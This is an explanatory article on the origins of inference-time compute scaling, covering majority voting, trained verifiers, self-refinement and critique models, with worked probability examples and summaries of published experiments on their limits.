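# Self-critique, self-verification and self-consistency as the origins of inference-time compute scaling

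## Four ways of reducing a model's errors, and what they cost to run

ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on large language models, which are programs that continue text. Developers first train a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts a huge body of writing well. They then run the trained model on people's questions. Engineers call this second stage inference, and they call the computation it uses inference-time compute or test-time compute. For years, the reliable way to get better answers was to train larger models on more data. Inference-time compute scaling uses more computation on each question without changing the trained model.

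Between 2021 and 2024, researchers proposed several techniques to reduce language models' errors, all of which run a model more than once per question. In voting, the model answers a question many times and the most common answer is selected. In self-refinement, the model comments on its own answer and then rewrites it. Two other techniques produce written criticism for a person judging the answer. The earlier one has the model criticise its own work, while the later one uses a separately trained critic. In January 2026, Raschka wrote in *Categories of Inference-Time Scaling for Improved LLM Reasoning* that every major provider of language models relies on some form of inference-time scaling.

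### How a model produces an answer

A model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token and adds it to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text, and this repeats until it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) surveys the many ways to pick tokens. The most common control is temperature, a number the program divides the scores by before converting them. Temperature 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and higher values make them more equal. At temperature 0, the program always picks the most likely token, which researchers call greedy decoding.

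Four friends eat at a restaurant for $90 and add a 20 percent tip, and three of them split the total because it is the fourth's birthday. The total is $108, so each of the three pays $36. Suppose a model working this out has written "divide $108 by" and gives the token "three" a probability of 60 percent and "four" 40 percent. At temperature 1, four runs in ten will divide by four and get $27. The share of wrong runs falls to about 36 percent at temperature 0.7 and to zero at temperature 0, and it rises to about 45 percent at temperature 2. But if the two probabilities were swapped, temperature 0 would give $27 every time, so a model can give the same answer on every run and still be wrong.

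Sampling is the main reason two runs differ, but not the only one. In the September 2025 post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines reported sending one model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 different texts. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and 8 gave it as New York City. The texts differed because the number of requests a server handles together changes the order in which it adds rounded numbers. The resulting tiny differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks.

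A model can also make fewer errors if it writes out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) obtained this reasoning by putting a few worked examples into the prompt. In one illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they spelled out the steps, it subtracted, added and reached the correct answer, 9. Each written step uses tokens, so a problem with more steps gets more computation. The tokens have to carry content, though, because when the researchers had models write a row of dots instead of reasoning, accuracy was about the same as without a chain of thought.

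### One bill, four methods

Voting is technically called self-consistency. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) prompted a model for a chain of thought, sampled 40 chains at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7, discarded the reasoning and returned the most common final answer. Forty attempts at the restaurant bill might give $36 in 24 cases, $27 in 13 and other answers in 3, so the vote would return $36. They hypothesized that correct chains agree on a result more often than mistaken ones do, even when their reasoning differs. The method needs no further training, second model or human labels. It does need answers that a program can match with one another, such as prices or multiple-choice letters, so it doesn't suit tasks like drafting an email, where two answers will hardly ever match.

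A year earlier, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had also sampled many answers, but they chose among them with a verifier, a model trained to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. To train it, they generated 100 solutions to each practice problem and labelled a solution correct if its final number was right, even if the reasoning was wrong. For each new problem, they sampled 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier scored highest, a method generally called best-of-N. Either voting or a verifier can succeed only if at least one of the N samples is correct, and the probability of this is called *coverage*.

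The same paper introduced GSM8K, the benchmark (a fixed set of test questions for comparing models) used for many of the early measurements. It has 8,500 grade-school word problems written by people, about 1,000 of them reserved for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. One, similar to the restaurant bill, asks how many sodas are left from three 12-packs after a party of six. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) noted that leading models did so well on GSM8K that it was no longer useful for comparing them, so the figures from 2021 to 2023 describe models much weaker than today's.

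Self-refinement revises one attempt instead of making many independent ones. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) used three prompts in turn to have a single model write an answer, comment on it and rewrite it in light of the comment. They wanted each comment to identify a specific phrase and a specific fix, and they allowed up to four rounds. They compare the process to a writer who drafts "Send me the data ASAP", notices that it sounds rude and softens it. In the bill example, the first run might give $27, the second might comment that the birthday guest does not pay, and the third would then divide by three. But the second run might equally well approve the $27, because the model gets no outside information that the answer is wrong. Researchers call revision without such information intrinsic self-correction. In some experiments, they supply the missing knowledge from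 an oracle, a source that already has the right answer, to measure how much perfect checking would help.

The two critique methods address a different problem, which arises in training chatbots. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People write model answers, and the language model learns to imitate them. People then compare pairs of outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. Reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, then shifts the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. The procedure depends on the raters' judgement, so if a rater accepts the $27 answer because the working looks tidy, the training rewards the mistake.

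Even a careful rater will miss errors in long programs or answers to specialist questions. Scalable oversight research looks for ways to supervise AI systems on work that people cannot easily judge unaided. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models on human-written critiques, mostly of short summaries of texts, and showed the models' critiques to human evaluators. The same model learned to write a summary, detect flaws in it, describe them and repair them. A rater of the bill would see "$27" with a remark that three people pay, not four, and would only have to check that remark. The approach assumes that checking a criticism is easier than finding the fault, which is plausible for a sum but less obvious for a long argument.

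Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a dedicated critic model that reviews computer code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, recorded what they had changed, and then rated competing critiques of the altered code, so they had a known fault to look for. In the bill example, a contractor would change "three" to "four" in a correct solution, and a critique that caught the change would tend to get a better rating than one that objected to the rounding. Critics also report faults that do not exist, so a human rater still checks the critiques and removes the false reports.

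All four methods in some way use the idea that recognising a good answer can be easier than producing one. A model's generation-verification gap is how much better it is at recognising good answers than at producing them. Voting relies on this gap least, because it does not inspect individual answers.

### Counting the cost

*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) gives rules of thumb for estimating the compute used in each. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and running the model takes about two. The compute for a single inference is roughly the square root of the compute for training, with wide variation. A model that took 10^24 operations to train would need about 10^12 for one inference, so even a forty-fold increase on one question is negligible compared with training. But a popular model performs so many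 inferences over its lifetime that together they often use far more compute than training did. A company that switched every customer to a 40-sample vote would multiply that larger share of its compute by about forty.

Within limits, training compute and inference compute can substitute for each other. In an example from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a model trained with a tenth as much compute as a larger model matched its score on a hard science test by using 1.6 million inference tokens, compared with the larger model's 111,300.

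For the four methods the simplest measure of cost is the number of times they call a model:

| Procedure | Model calls | What sets the calls off |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 1 | a question |
| Vote, as Wang and colleagues ran it | 40 | a question |
| Verifier ranking, as Cobbe and colleagues ran it | 100 answers, 100 scorings | a question |
| Self-refinement, one round | 3 | a question |
| Self-refinement, four rounds | 9 | a question |
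| Answer with one critique | 2 | an answer that a rater checks |
| Critic with search, as McAleese and colleagues ran it | 1 answer, 28 sampled critiques | an answer that a rater checks |

The number of calls is only a rough measure of cost, because calls differ in length, and in self-refinement each new prompt carries all the earlier drafts and comments, so later calls cost more than the first. The methods also differ in how long they take, since forty votes can run in parallel but a revision can't start until the comment is finished. The last column matters because of a distinction Ord (2025) draws in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* between inference that improves a product in customers' hands and inference that forms part of training inside the lab. A critic that assists raters is part of training, and users never pay directly for its 28 samples.

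The computation a reasoning model uses has to be measured in tokens rather than calls, because a single call may contain a draft, an objection and a second draft. Developers train these models, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought before answering. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first to become widely known. According to OpenAI, training taught it to recognise and correct its mistakes and to change approach when one was not working. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) classifies voting as parallel scaling, self-refinement as sequential scaling, and reasoning models, which themselves determine how long to continue, as internal scaling.

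### Accuracy or oversight

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) introduced the phrase "capabilities externalities" for unintended capability gains from safety research. One of its examples is work on making models truthful. In economics, an externality is a side effect, so whether the word fits depends on whether the researchers intended the gains.

The term "safety research" does not fit voting. Wang and colleagues proposed self-consistency as a replacement for greedy decoding, with the aim of raising scores on reasoning tests. Cobbe and colleagues' verifiers were also meant to raise scores, as was self-refinement, which Madaan and colleagues presented as a way of improving even the strongest models "at test-time". Fewer errors do make a system more reliable, but if that were enough, nearly every improvement in accuracy would count as safety research and the term would be too broad to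 be useful.

Critiques are the better candidate, because Saunders et al. and McAleese et al. set out to strengthen human judgement, and any gain in the model's own abilities would be incidental to that. But critiques are still an imperfect fit. Saunders et al. tested whether models could use critiques to improve their own answers and listed the result among their contributions, so they were looking for such a gain. Better raters also improve RLHF, which makes the assistant more capable.

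### Timeline

- 2021: Cobbe and colleagues release GSM8K and rank sampled solutions with a trained verifier.
- January 2022: Wei and colleagues introduce chain-of-thought prompting.
- March 2022: OpenAI describes InstructGPT and the three steps of RLHF.
- March 2022: Wang and colleagues propose self-consistency.
- June 2022: Saunders and colleagues train models to write critiques for human evaluators.
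- June 2022: *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* introduces the term "capabilities externalities".
- March 2023: Madaan and colleagues propose Self-Refine.
- July 2023: Villalobos and Atkinson estimate how far inference compute can replace training compute.
- June 2024: McAleese and colleagues present CriticGPT.
- September 2024: OpenAI releases o1-preview, an early version of its reasoning model o1.
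- December 2024: OpenAI releases the full o1.
- January 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, a reasoning model comparable to o1 at lower cost.
- January 2026: Raschka reports that all major providers use some form of inference-time scaling.
- April 2026: The Chinese company Moonshot AI releases Kimi K2.6, which divides a task among as many as 300 sub-agents.

The first 40-sample votes came less than three years before a commercial model built around long reasoning at inference time. How did each method use extra runs of a model to get better answers, and where did the gains stop? Could the people who proposed these methods have known, from the evidence they had then, that they were also showing how to make models more capable by using more computation?

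## Why voting, checking and revising can improve answers, and where each stops

Voting, checking and revising each improve answers only up to a limit, which differs by method. With enough votes, majority voting returns the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right. With enough samples, the accuracy of checking equals the fraction of accepted answers that are right. With repeated revision, accuracy levels off when the model spoils as many right answers as it fixes wrong ones. Each limit follows from a short probability calculation, but the inputs are hard to estimate.

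### The vote follows the most common answer

Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model gives the right one 60 percent of the time. If it answers three times independently, the chance that all three answers are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority answer is therefore right 64.8 percent of the time. That rises to 68.3 percent with five samples, about 90 percent with 41 and about 98 percent with 101.

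Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about committees, says that adding independent voters makes the majority more accurate if each voter is right more than half the time, and less accurate if each is right less than half the time. At 40 percent accuracy, a three-vote majority is right 35.2 percent of the time and a five-vote majority 31.7 percent. *Odds Law* (2026) bounds the probability that the majority is wrong at exp(−2n(p − 0.5)²), for n votes and an accuracy p above one half. Because the bound depends on the square of the lead over one half, a model that is right 55 percent of the time needs about four times as many votes as one at 60 percent for the same guarantee.

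Most questions have more than two possible answers, so the right answer can win the vote without a majority, as long as it is more common than each wrong answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40 percent of the time and three wrong answers 20 percent each. The right answer leads by 20 points, and more votes make it more likely to win. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that K votes return the most common answer with probability at least 1 − (M − 1)exp(−Kγ²/2), where M is the number of possible answers and γ is the leader's margin over the runner-up. In this example M is 4 and γ is 0.2, so 205 votes guarantee at least a 95 percent chance that the right answer wins. The bound is conservative, so fewer votes are usually enough.

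Now suppose the model still gives the right answer 40 percent of the time but gives one particular wrong answer 50 percent of the time. The same theorem applies, but the most common answer is now wrong. A vote over 100 samples is right only about 14 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for a single sample, and the figure approaches zero as the number of samples grows. In the restaurant example, this would happen if the model usually overlooked the birthday and divided by four, because that misreading would repeatedly give $27, while arithmetic slips would give many different totals.

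A model's accuracy on single samples does not determine how accurate voting over its samples will be. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) gives an example in which nine responses are drawn at random from a pool containing 12 wrong ones. The vote is right 20.5 percent of the time if the wrong responses all agree, and 97.8 percent if they all differ. (The published figures fit a pool of 20, with 8 right.) Voting therefore depends on Wang and colleagues' hypothesis that correct chains agree more often than mistaken ones, which can be true for one question and false for another.

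As votes are added, the score on a whole test levels off at the share of questions whose most common answer is right. Bay and Yearick (2026) call this share the modal ceiling in *When More Sampling Hurts*. Before leveling off, the score can rise and then fall. For example, on a two-answer test, each sample might be right 80 percent of the time for half the questions and 45 percent for the other half. One sample scores 62.5 percent. Eleven votes score about 68 percent, because accuracy on the hard questions has fallen by less than accuracy on the easy ones has risen. By 101 votes, accuracy on the hard questions has fallen further and the score is about 58 percent. With more votes, it approaches 50 percent.

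*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), the paper on Google's mathematics model Minerva, came out three months after self-consistency and explains in a short appendix why the gains from voting level off. When the two leading answers each have a probability near one half, telling them apart with 95 percent confidence takes about 4/(p₁ − p₂)² samples, where p₁ and p₂ are their probabilities. A 20-point lead needs about 100 samples and a 10-point lead about 400, and further votes only confirm the result.

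### Coverage keeps rising

If each sample is right with probability p, all N samples are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N, so coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For the question on which the right answer lost the vote by 40 percent to 50, coverage is 99.4 percent with ten samples. The right answer is almost certainly among them, but the vote still tends to pick the wrong one. If the right answer turns up on average once in 100 samples, coverage is 63 percent after 100 samples and 99 percent after 500.

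A verifier can improve on voting by at most the gap between the vote's accuracy and coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, compared the two using 10,000 published samples for each of 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. For Meta's small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the vote's accuracy levelled off near 43 percent, while coverage reached 98 percent. On more than half the problems, the model produced the right answer at least once but the vote did not select it.

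More varied samples also affect the two curves differently. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) points out that coverage benefits from any probability on the right answer, however small, whereas voting works only if that answer is the most likely one. Raising the temperature can therefore help a system with a good verifier but leave voting no better or make it worse.

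The coverage formula holds for a single question, but it overestimates coverage when applied to the average success rate across questions of varying difficulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems on an average of 27 percent of tries, which would imply 96 percent coverage after ten tries if all the problems were equally hard. Iyengar found 61 percent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Bay and Yearick prove that using the average always gives an upper limit on coverage when difficulty varies. For example, if success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, ten tries would miss 1 question in 11, while the formula would predict 1 in 1,024 from the 50 percent average.

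### A verifier stops at its own precision

Suppose 20 percent of a model's answers to a question are right, and a verifier accepts 90 percent of the right answers and 10 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 200 are right and the verifier accepts 180 of them. The other 800 are wrong and it accepts 80. About 69 percent of the 260 accepted answers are therefore right.

Write p for the share of answers that are right, t for the rate at which the verifier accepts right answers and f for the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right, known as the verifier's precision, is then

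pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Drawing more samples produces more accepted answers in the same proportions, so a system that returns one of them at random can never be right more often than this. Iyengar derives how quickly it gets there. If s = pt + (1 − p)f is the chance that the verifier accepts any one sample, the success rate after N samples is the ceiling multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^N. In the example, s is 0.26:

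| Samples | Coverage | Success with the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% |
| 3 | 49% | 41% |
| 10 | 89% | 66% |
| 20 | 99% | 69% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 69% |

With a single sample, the verifier slightly lowers the share of correct answers, because it rejects some right answers and there are no other samples to replace them. When Iyengar used a verifier to filter an AI agent's single attempt at fixing each software bug, the share of bugs fixed fell from 32.5 to 25.1 percent.

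In odds form, the verifier multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f. Here t/f is 9, so odds of 1 to 4 become 9 to 4. On a harder question, where only 2 percent of answers are right, the same verifier turns odds of 1 to 49 into 9 to 49, and the ceiling drops to about 16 percent. An imperfect verifier's ceiling is therefore lowest on hard questions, where people most want help. In the first example, accepting wrong answers does more harm than rejecting right ones. If the verifier accepted every right answer, the ceiling would rise only from 69 to 71 percent, but if it accepted 1 percent of wrong answers instead of 10, the ceiling would be 96 percent. If f is zero, as it is for a program that checks formal proofs, the ceiling is 100 percent, provided the model sometimes finds a proof.

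A stricter verifier requires more samples. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) analyses a system that samples until the verifier accepts an answer, which takes 1/s samples on average, or about 4 in the example. A stricter threshold might halve the true acceptance rate t to 0.45 and cut the false acceptance rate f to 0.02. The accuracy ceiling would then rise to about 85 percent, and the average number of samples to more than 9. The extra computation improves accuracy only if raising the threshold reduces false acceptances by a larger proportion than true ones.

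Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that a weak model can never catch up with a strong one, however many attempts it makes, if the answers a verifier accepts from it are right less often than the strong model's single answers. They tested this with short programming tasks, using each benchmark's ordinary tests as the verifier and a larger hidden set of tests to determine which programs were actually correct. In many cases, an unlimited number of attempts by a weaker model would not match one attempt by GPT-4o. When the penalty for accepting a wrong program was four times the benefit of accepting a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even with no penalty for computation. The model solves the easy tasks in its first few attempts, so programs accepted later come mostly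 from hard tasks and are more often wrong.

Best-of-N returns the answer that Cobbe and colleagues' verifier scores highest. Iyengar shows that the limit is then the precision among the very highest-scoring answers, which can be better or worse than the average precision over all accepted answers. If the highest-scoring answers are mostly right, more samples keep helping. If a few wrong answers get extremely high scores, a larger N makes it more likely that one of them is sampled and returned, which may explain the decline that Cobbe and colleagues saw beyond 400 samples.

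A similar danger arises when a verifier steers the reasoning while the model is still writing it. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with scoring finished answers, which cannot help if the model hardly ever writes a correct solution. Steering can help in that case, but it discards unpromising beginnings early. This may drive all the surviving attempts towards the same mistake, and a wider search can make the result worse.

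### Revision settles at a balance

Now suppose a model revises its answer repeatedly. In each round it spoils a right answer with probability a and repairs a wrong one with probability b. If A is the current accuracy, the accuracy after one more round is

A(1 − a) + (1 − A)b

Suppose each round of revision makes a fraction a of the correct answers wrong and corrects a fraction b of the wrong ones. Accuracy stops changing when gains equal losses, at b/(a + b), which is 80 percent if a = 0.05 and b = 0.2. A model that starts at 60 percent rises to 65 percent after one round, 69 percent after two and 74 percent after four. A model that starts at 95 percent falls to 91 percent after one round and 85 percent after four. Each round multiplies the distance from 80 percent by 1 − a − b = 0.75.

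The starting accuracy doesn't affect where the process ends, only whether the model gains or loses accuracy on the way. A model at 95 percent has 19 right answers for every wrong one, so revision helps only if b, the chance of repairing a wrong answer, is more than 19 times a, the chance of spoiling a right one. This is a strong reason to expect self-refinement to help less as a model improves, unless the model also becomes much better at leaving right answers alone.

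Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this model and tested it on eight language models and eight benchmarks. They measured the two rates in a single round and used them to predict five rounds, and the predicted curves were close to the observed ones. Artificially changing the starting accuracy did not change the final accuracy. But their prompt only asked the question again, so the result may not apply to the detailed comments that Madaan and colleagues asked for.

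The model also treats a and b as constant over the rounds, which can't be quite right if questions differ. Suppose the language model repairs 40 percent of its wrong answers on half the questions it missed and none on the other half. The average repair rate in the first round is 20 percent. Repairable questions then make up a smaller share of those still wrong, so the rate falls to 15 percent in the next round. Five rounds may be too few to show this decline clearly, but a forecast for 50 rounds would probably be too high.

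If an oracle stops the model from changing right answers, a is zero, and the accuracy after r rounds is 1 − (1 − b)^r(1 − A), which approaches 100 percent as r grows. A model that starts at 60 percent with b = 0.2 would reach 96 percent in ten rounds. This is the coverage formula with b in place of p, applied to the questions the model first got wrong, because the model retries each time it is wrong and keeps its first right answer. A large gain with an oracle therefore shows that the model can eventually produce the right answer, but it is little evidence of whether the model can tell that an answer is wrong.

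### Errors that repeat

Independence matters most when a system checks the same answer several times. If three checkers with the verifier's rates, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, vote on each answer and make independent errors, the majority accepts 97.2 percent of right answers and 2.8 percent of wrong ones. This raises the ceiling on the 20 percent question from 69 to 90 percent. If all three make the same errors, the majority is no better than one checker, and the ceiling stays at 69 percent.

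Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight language models on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH. A third of these answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight models. Taking the majority of nine checks, each by a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1 to 95.5 percent and that of wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 percent, a larger proportional increase. The extra checks lowered the ceiling on 61 percent of the problems and made almost no difference on average. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the same procedure cut wrong acceptances by a quarter and added 4.8 points to accuracy with 64 samples. Taking a majority amplifies whatever most of the checks find. It raises the ceiling only if it increases t/f, which means the acceptance rate for right answers must grow by a larger factor than the rate for wrong ones.

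Samples from a single model are different because, once the question is fixed, the runs draw their tokens separately. Bay and Yearick measured almost no dependence between them. The runs share the question's difficulty and the model's habitual mistakes, but the vote and coverage formulas already include both when applied to each question separately. Shared difficulty does limit how precisely a benchmark can measure accuracy. If ρ is the correlation between the results of two attempts at the same problem, n attempts give as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, and never more than 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.1, a thousand attempts measure the model's accuracy about as precisely as ten independent ones.

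Adding another model brings less variety than one might hope. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B tend to fail on the same MATH problems, and their success rates have a correlation of 0.80. Mixing their samples added 1.6 points, compared with the 5 points Iyengar calculates it would have added if their failures were independent.

Shared errors are most likely in self-verification, because the same model writes the answer and judges it. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. They measured a verifier's value as its precision minus the accuracy of the model it checks, which would be 69 − 20 = 49 points in the example above. Verification helped least when models checked their own answers, somewhat more when they checked those of another model in the same family, and most when they checked those of an unrelated model. The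 more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's mistakes. Newer reasoning models gained almost nothing from a separate round of self-verification. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check themselves while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of the outputs of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, compared with 1 to 2 percent for older families.

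### When checking is easier than solving

A verifier needs t to be well above f, and people usually expect this because of the generation-verification gap. They often support the gap with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A finished sudoku is quick to check for repeated digits, but filling in a large one can take a very long search. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and P is the class of problems that are quick to solve. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

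*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks about a line that turns around one point after another. Its solution fits in a few sentences and uses no advanced knowledge, yet only a handful of more than 600 contestants found it.

A trained model can also be better at checking answers than at writing them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a language model can learn to score right answers above wrong ones while its chance of writing a right answer grows by no more than a constant factor. Its experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network that visit every point exactly once. A small model learned to tell valid cycles from invalid ones accurately but could not produce a single valid one.

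The analogy is limited because complexity theory describes how the work of an error-free procedure grows with the size of the problem, while a language model's check is another run that can err. The theory also assumes that a solution contains what is needed to check it, as a filled-in sudoku does, but a bare final answer may not. In the restaurant bill problem, multiplying $36 by three gives $108, which confirms the division. But $27 times four is also $108, so the wrong answer passes the same test. To catch the mistake, the checker has to reread the question and work out who pays, which is most of the original task.

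Checking a factual answer may be no easier than producing it, because both require the same knowledge. Someone who does not know the capital of a country cannot work out whether a proposed city is right. Lu and colleagues found that verification helped more with sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than with questions that test knowledge.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, nevertheless found a gap for facts that arises from training. They taught eight small models invented facts, such as the cure for a fictitious disease, and tested them as training went on. All the models could recognise a fact before they could recall it. With more training, recall usually caught up, so this kind of gap is a stage in learning rather than a fixed property of the task. When the researchers then changed a fact, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new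 answers as correct. In the verifier formula, t stayed high and f rose, which is the more damaging direction.

Davidson and colleagues add a third, aesthetic kind of gap, in which people can recognise great prose without being able to write it. It is the most relevant kind for judging emails or essays, and the hardest to measure because there is no agreed right answer. A gap measured in one domain is weak evidence for a gap in another.

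### A proof that verification wins, under conditions

The best-known theorem comparing methods with and without verification is about training. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of further training a model that may use up to H tokens on a problem. A verifier-free method imitates n correct solutions from an expert, which may be a person, a search program or a larger model. A verifier-based method instead receives correctness labels for n of the model's own attempts, trains a verifier on them and then trains the model towards answers that the verifier rates highly.

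The reward is 0 for each token until the model reaches the correct solution and 1 for each token after that, so a model that solves the problem earlier gets a higher total reward. Under the conditions below, the imitating model falls short of the best available expert by an amount on the order of H/√n in the worst case, while the verifier-trained model falls short by at most an amount on the order of H/n. If n grows in proportion to H, the first shortfall grows like √H and the second stays roughly constant. At H = n = 10,000, they are 100 and 1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

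The proof needs three main conditions:

- The starting model's correct solutions vary widely in length, so that an imitator has to copy a jumble of efficient and roundabout ones.
- The model has a fair chance of producing a solution clearly better than its own average, so that there is something good for the verifier to find. Setlur and colleagues call this anti-concentration.
- The number of training examples grows at least in proportion to the token budget.

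The theorem restricts the comparison to experts that do not differ too much from the starting model. It does not assume that learning to verify is easier than learning to generate (the generation-verification gap), so it gives a reason to use a verifier even where that gap is in doubt.

This result applies less to the earlier methods than the title suggests. "Verifier-free" here means imitating finished solutions, which self-consistency does not do, so the theorem does not show that best-of-N beats a vote. The lower limit is for the worst case within a family of possible experts, and a particular set of expert solutions may be easier to imitate. The total reward can be as high as H, so a gap of order √H grows in absolute terms but shrinks as a share of the maximum. At 10,000 tokens, it would be about 1 percent if the constants are near one.

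The experiments make the result more convincing than the proof alone. Setlur and colleagues found that Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters meet the first two conditions. In tests on mathematics problems, verifier-based methods did better, and their advantage grew with the number of tokens.

### What the formulas leave to measurement

Theory gives the shape of each curve and the point where it stops, but not the values of p, t, f, a and b, which are not fixed for a given method. Even f depends on the model being checked as well as the verifier. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and found that its ordinary tests accepted 1.5 percent of the wrong programs by the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31 percent of those by GPT-4o. A strong model's mistakes are subtler. Stroebl and colleagues found that the weaker models' accepted programs were more often wrong.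 Both findings can hold because a strong model writes fewer wrong programs. Suppose a strong model is right 90 percent of the time with f at 0.31, a weak one is right 10 percent of the time with f at 0.015, and the tests accept every right program. By the formula, 97 percent of the strong model's accepted programs are then right, compared with 88 percent of the weak model's.

The formulas are useful once someone has measured these quantities. Iyengar estimated them from a few dozen labelled samples per problem and used them to decide how many samples to draw, from which models, and how much to verify. On new problems, the resulting plans came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the comparison, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. Extra checks by the same judges helped on GPQA but not on MATH-500, which shows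 why a fixed rule fails, since no one could have predicted from the theory alone which benchmark would benefit.

The formulas also don't show which method improves answers most for a given amount of compute, because they count votes, verdicts and rounds rather than tokens. They apply only to answers that are clearly right or wrong, so they don't cover the summaries that Saunders and colleagues had their models criticise.

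## Experiments on voting and on ranking answers with a trained verifier

In 2021, the usual way to make a language model better at a task was fine-tuning, or further training on examples of that task. Cobbe and colleagues, at OpenAI, fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on the 7,500 practice problems in GSM8K and had each version answer every test problem once. The largest, with 175 billion parameters, solved about 35 percent, according to a figure Wang and colleagues later quoted. Extending the trend across model sizes, Cobbe and colleagues estimated that reaching 80 percent this way would take a model with 10^16 parameters, more than 50,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3. They called the extrapolation naive, but it gave them a reason to look for a method whose results improved faster.

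### A verifier in place of a larger model

The verifier method began with the same fine-tuning but stopped after two passes through the practice problems instead of the baseline's twenty. With more passes, a 6-billion-parameter model kept getting better at answering in a single try, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 tries fell sharply because it had become overconfident and its solutions too similar. That share mattered more than single-try accuracy because the verifier had many solutions to choose from.

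This lightly trained model, the generator, then produced about 750,000 solutions to the practice problems. The verifier was a copy of the generator, trained for one pass on these solutions and their right-or-wrong labels. It learned to estimate, after every token, the chance that the solution would be correct. This was harder to learn than scoring only finished solutions, but a verifier that scored only finished solutions soon began to overfit its training data, and the token-by-token verifier overtook it. The token-by-token verifier then ranked 100 solutions to each test problem, sampled at temperature 0.7.

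With the full training set, the 6-billion-parameter generator and verifier slightly outscored the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. Cobbe and colleagues equated the gain with a 30-fold increase in model size. But generating and scoring 100 solutions with the small models takes about seven times as much computation as generating one solution of the same length with the large model, assuming two operations per parameter for each token. A verifier of the same size as the large model also raised that model's score from about 35 to 55 percent.

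Ranking beat plain fine-tuning only when there were enough training problems. Cobbe and colleagues believed that with small sets, the verifier memorised right answers before it could learn what sound reasoning looks like. They also varied the sizes of the generator and the verifier separately, and a large generator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse. They suspected that the verifier often relied on rough cues to tell a given generator's good solutions from its bad ones, rather than checking them thoroughly.

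Rough cues would also explain why accuracy fell beyond 400 solutions per problem, since a verifier that relies on them can score some wrong solutions very highly. Fadeeva and colleagues saw a similar decline in 2026 when they used a verifier to guide a model as it wrote solutions. Widening the search eventually lowered accuracy on science questions and olympiad problems, which were outside the verifier's training material. The same kind of search stayed competitive on MATH, which the training material covered.

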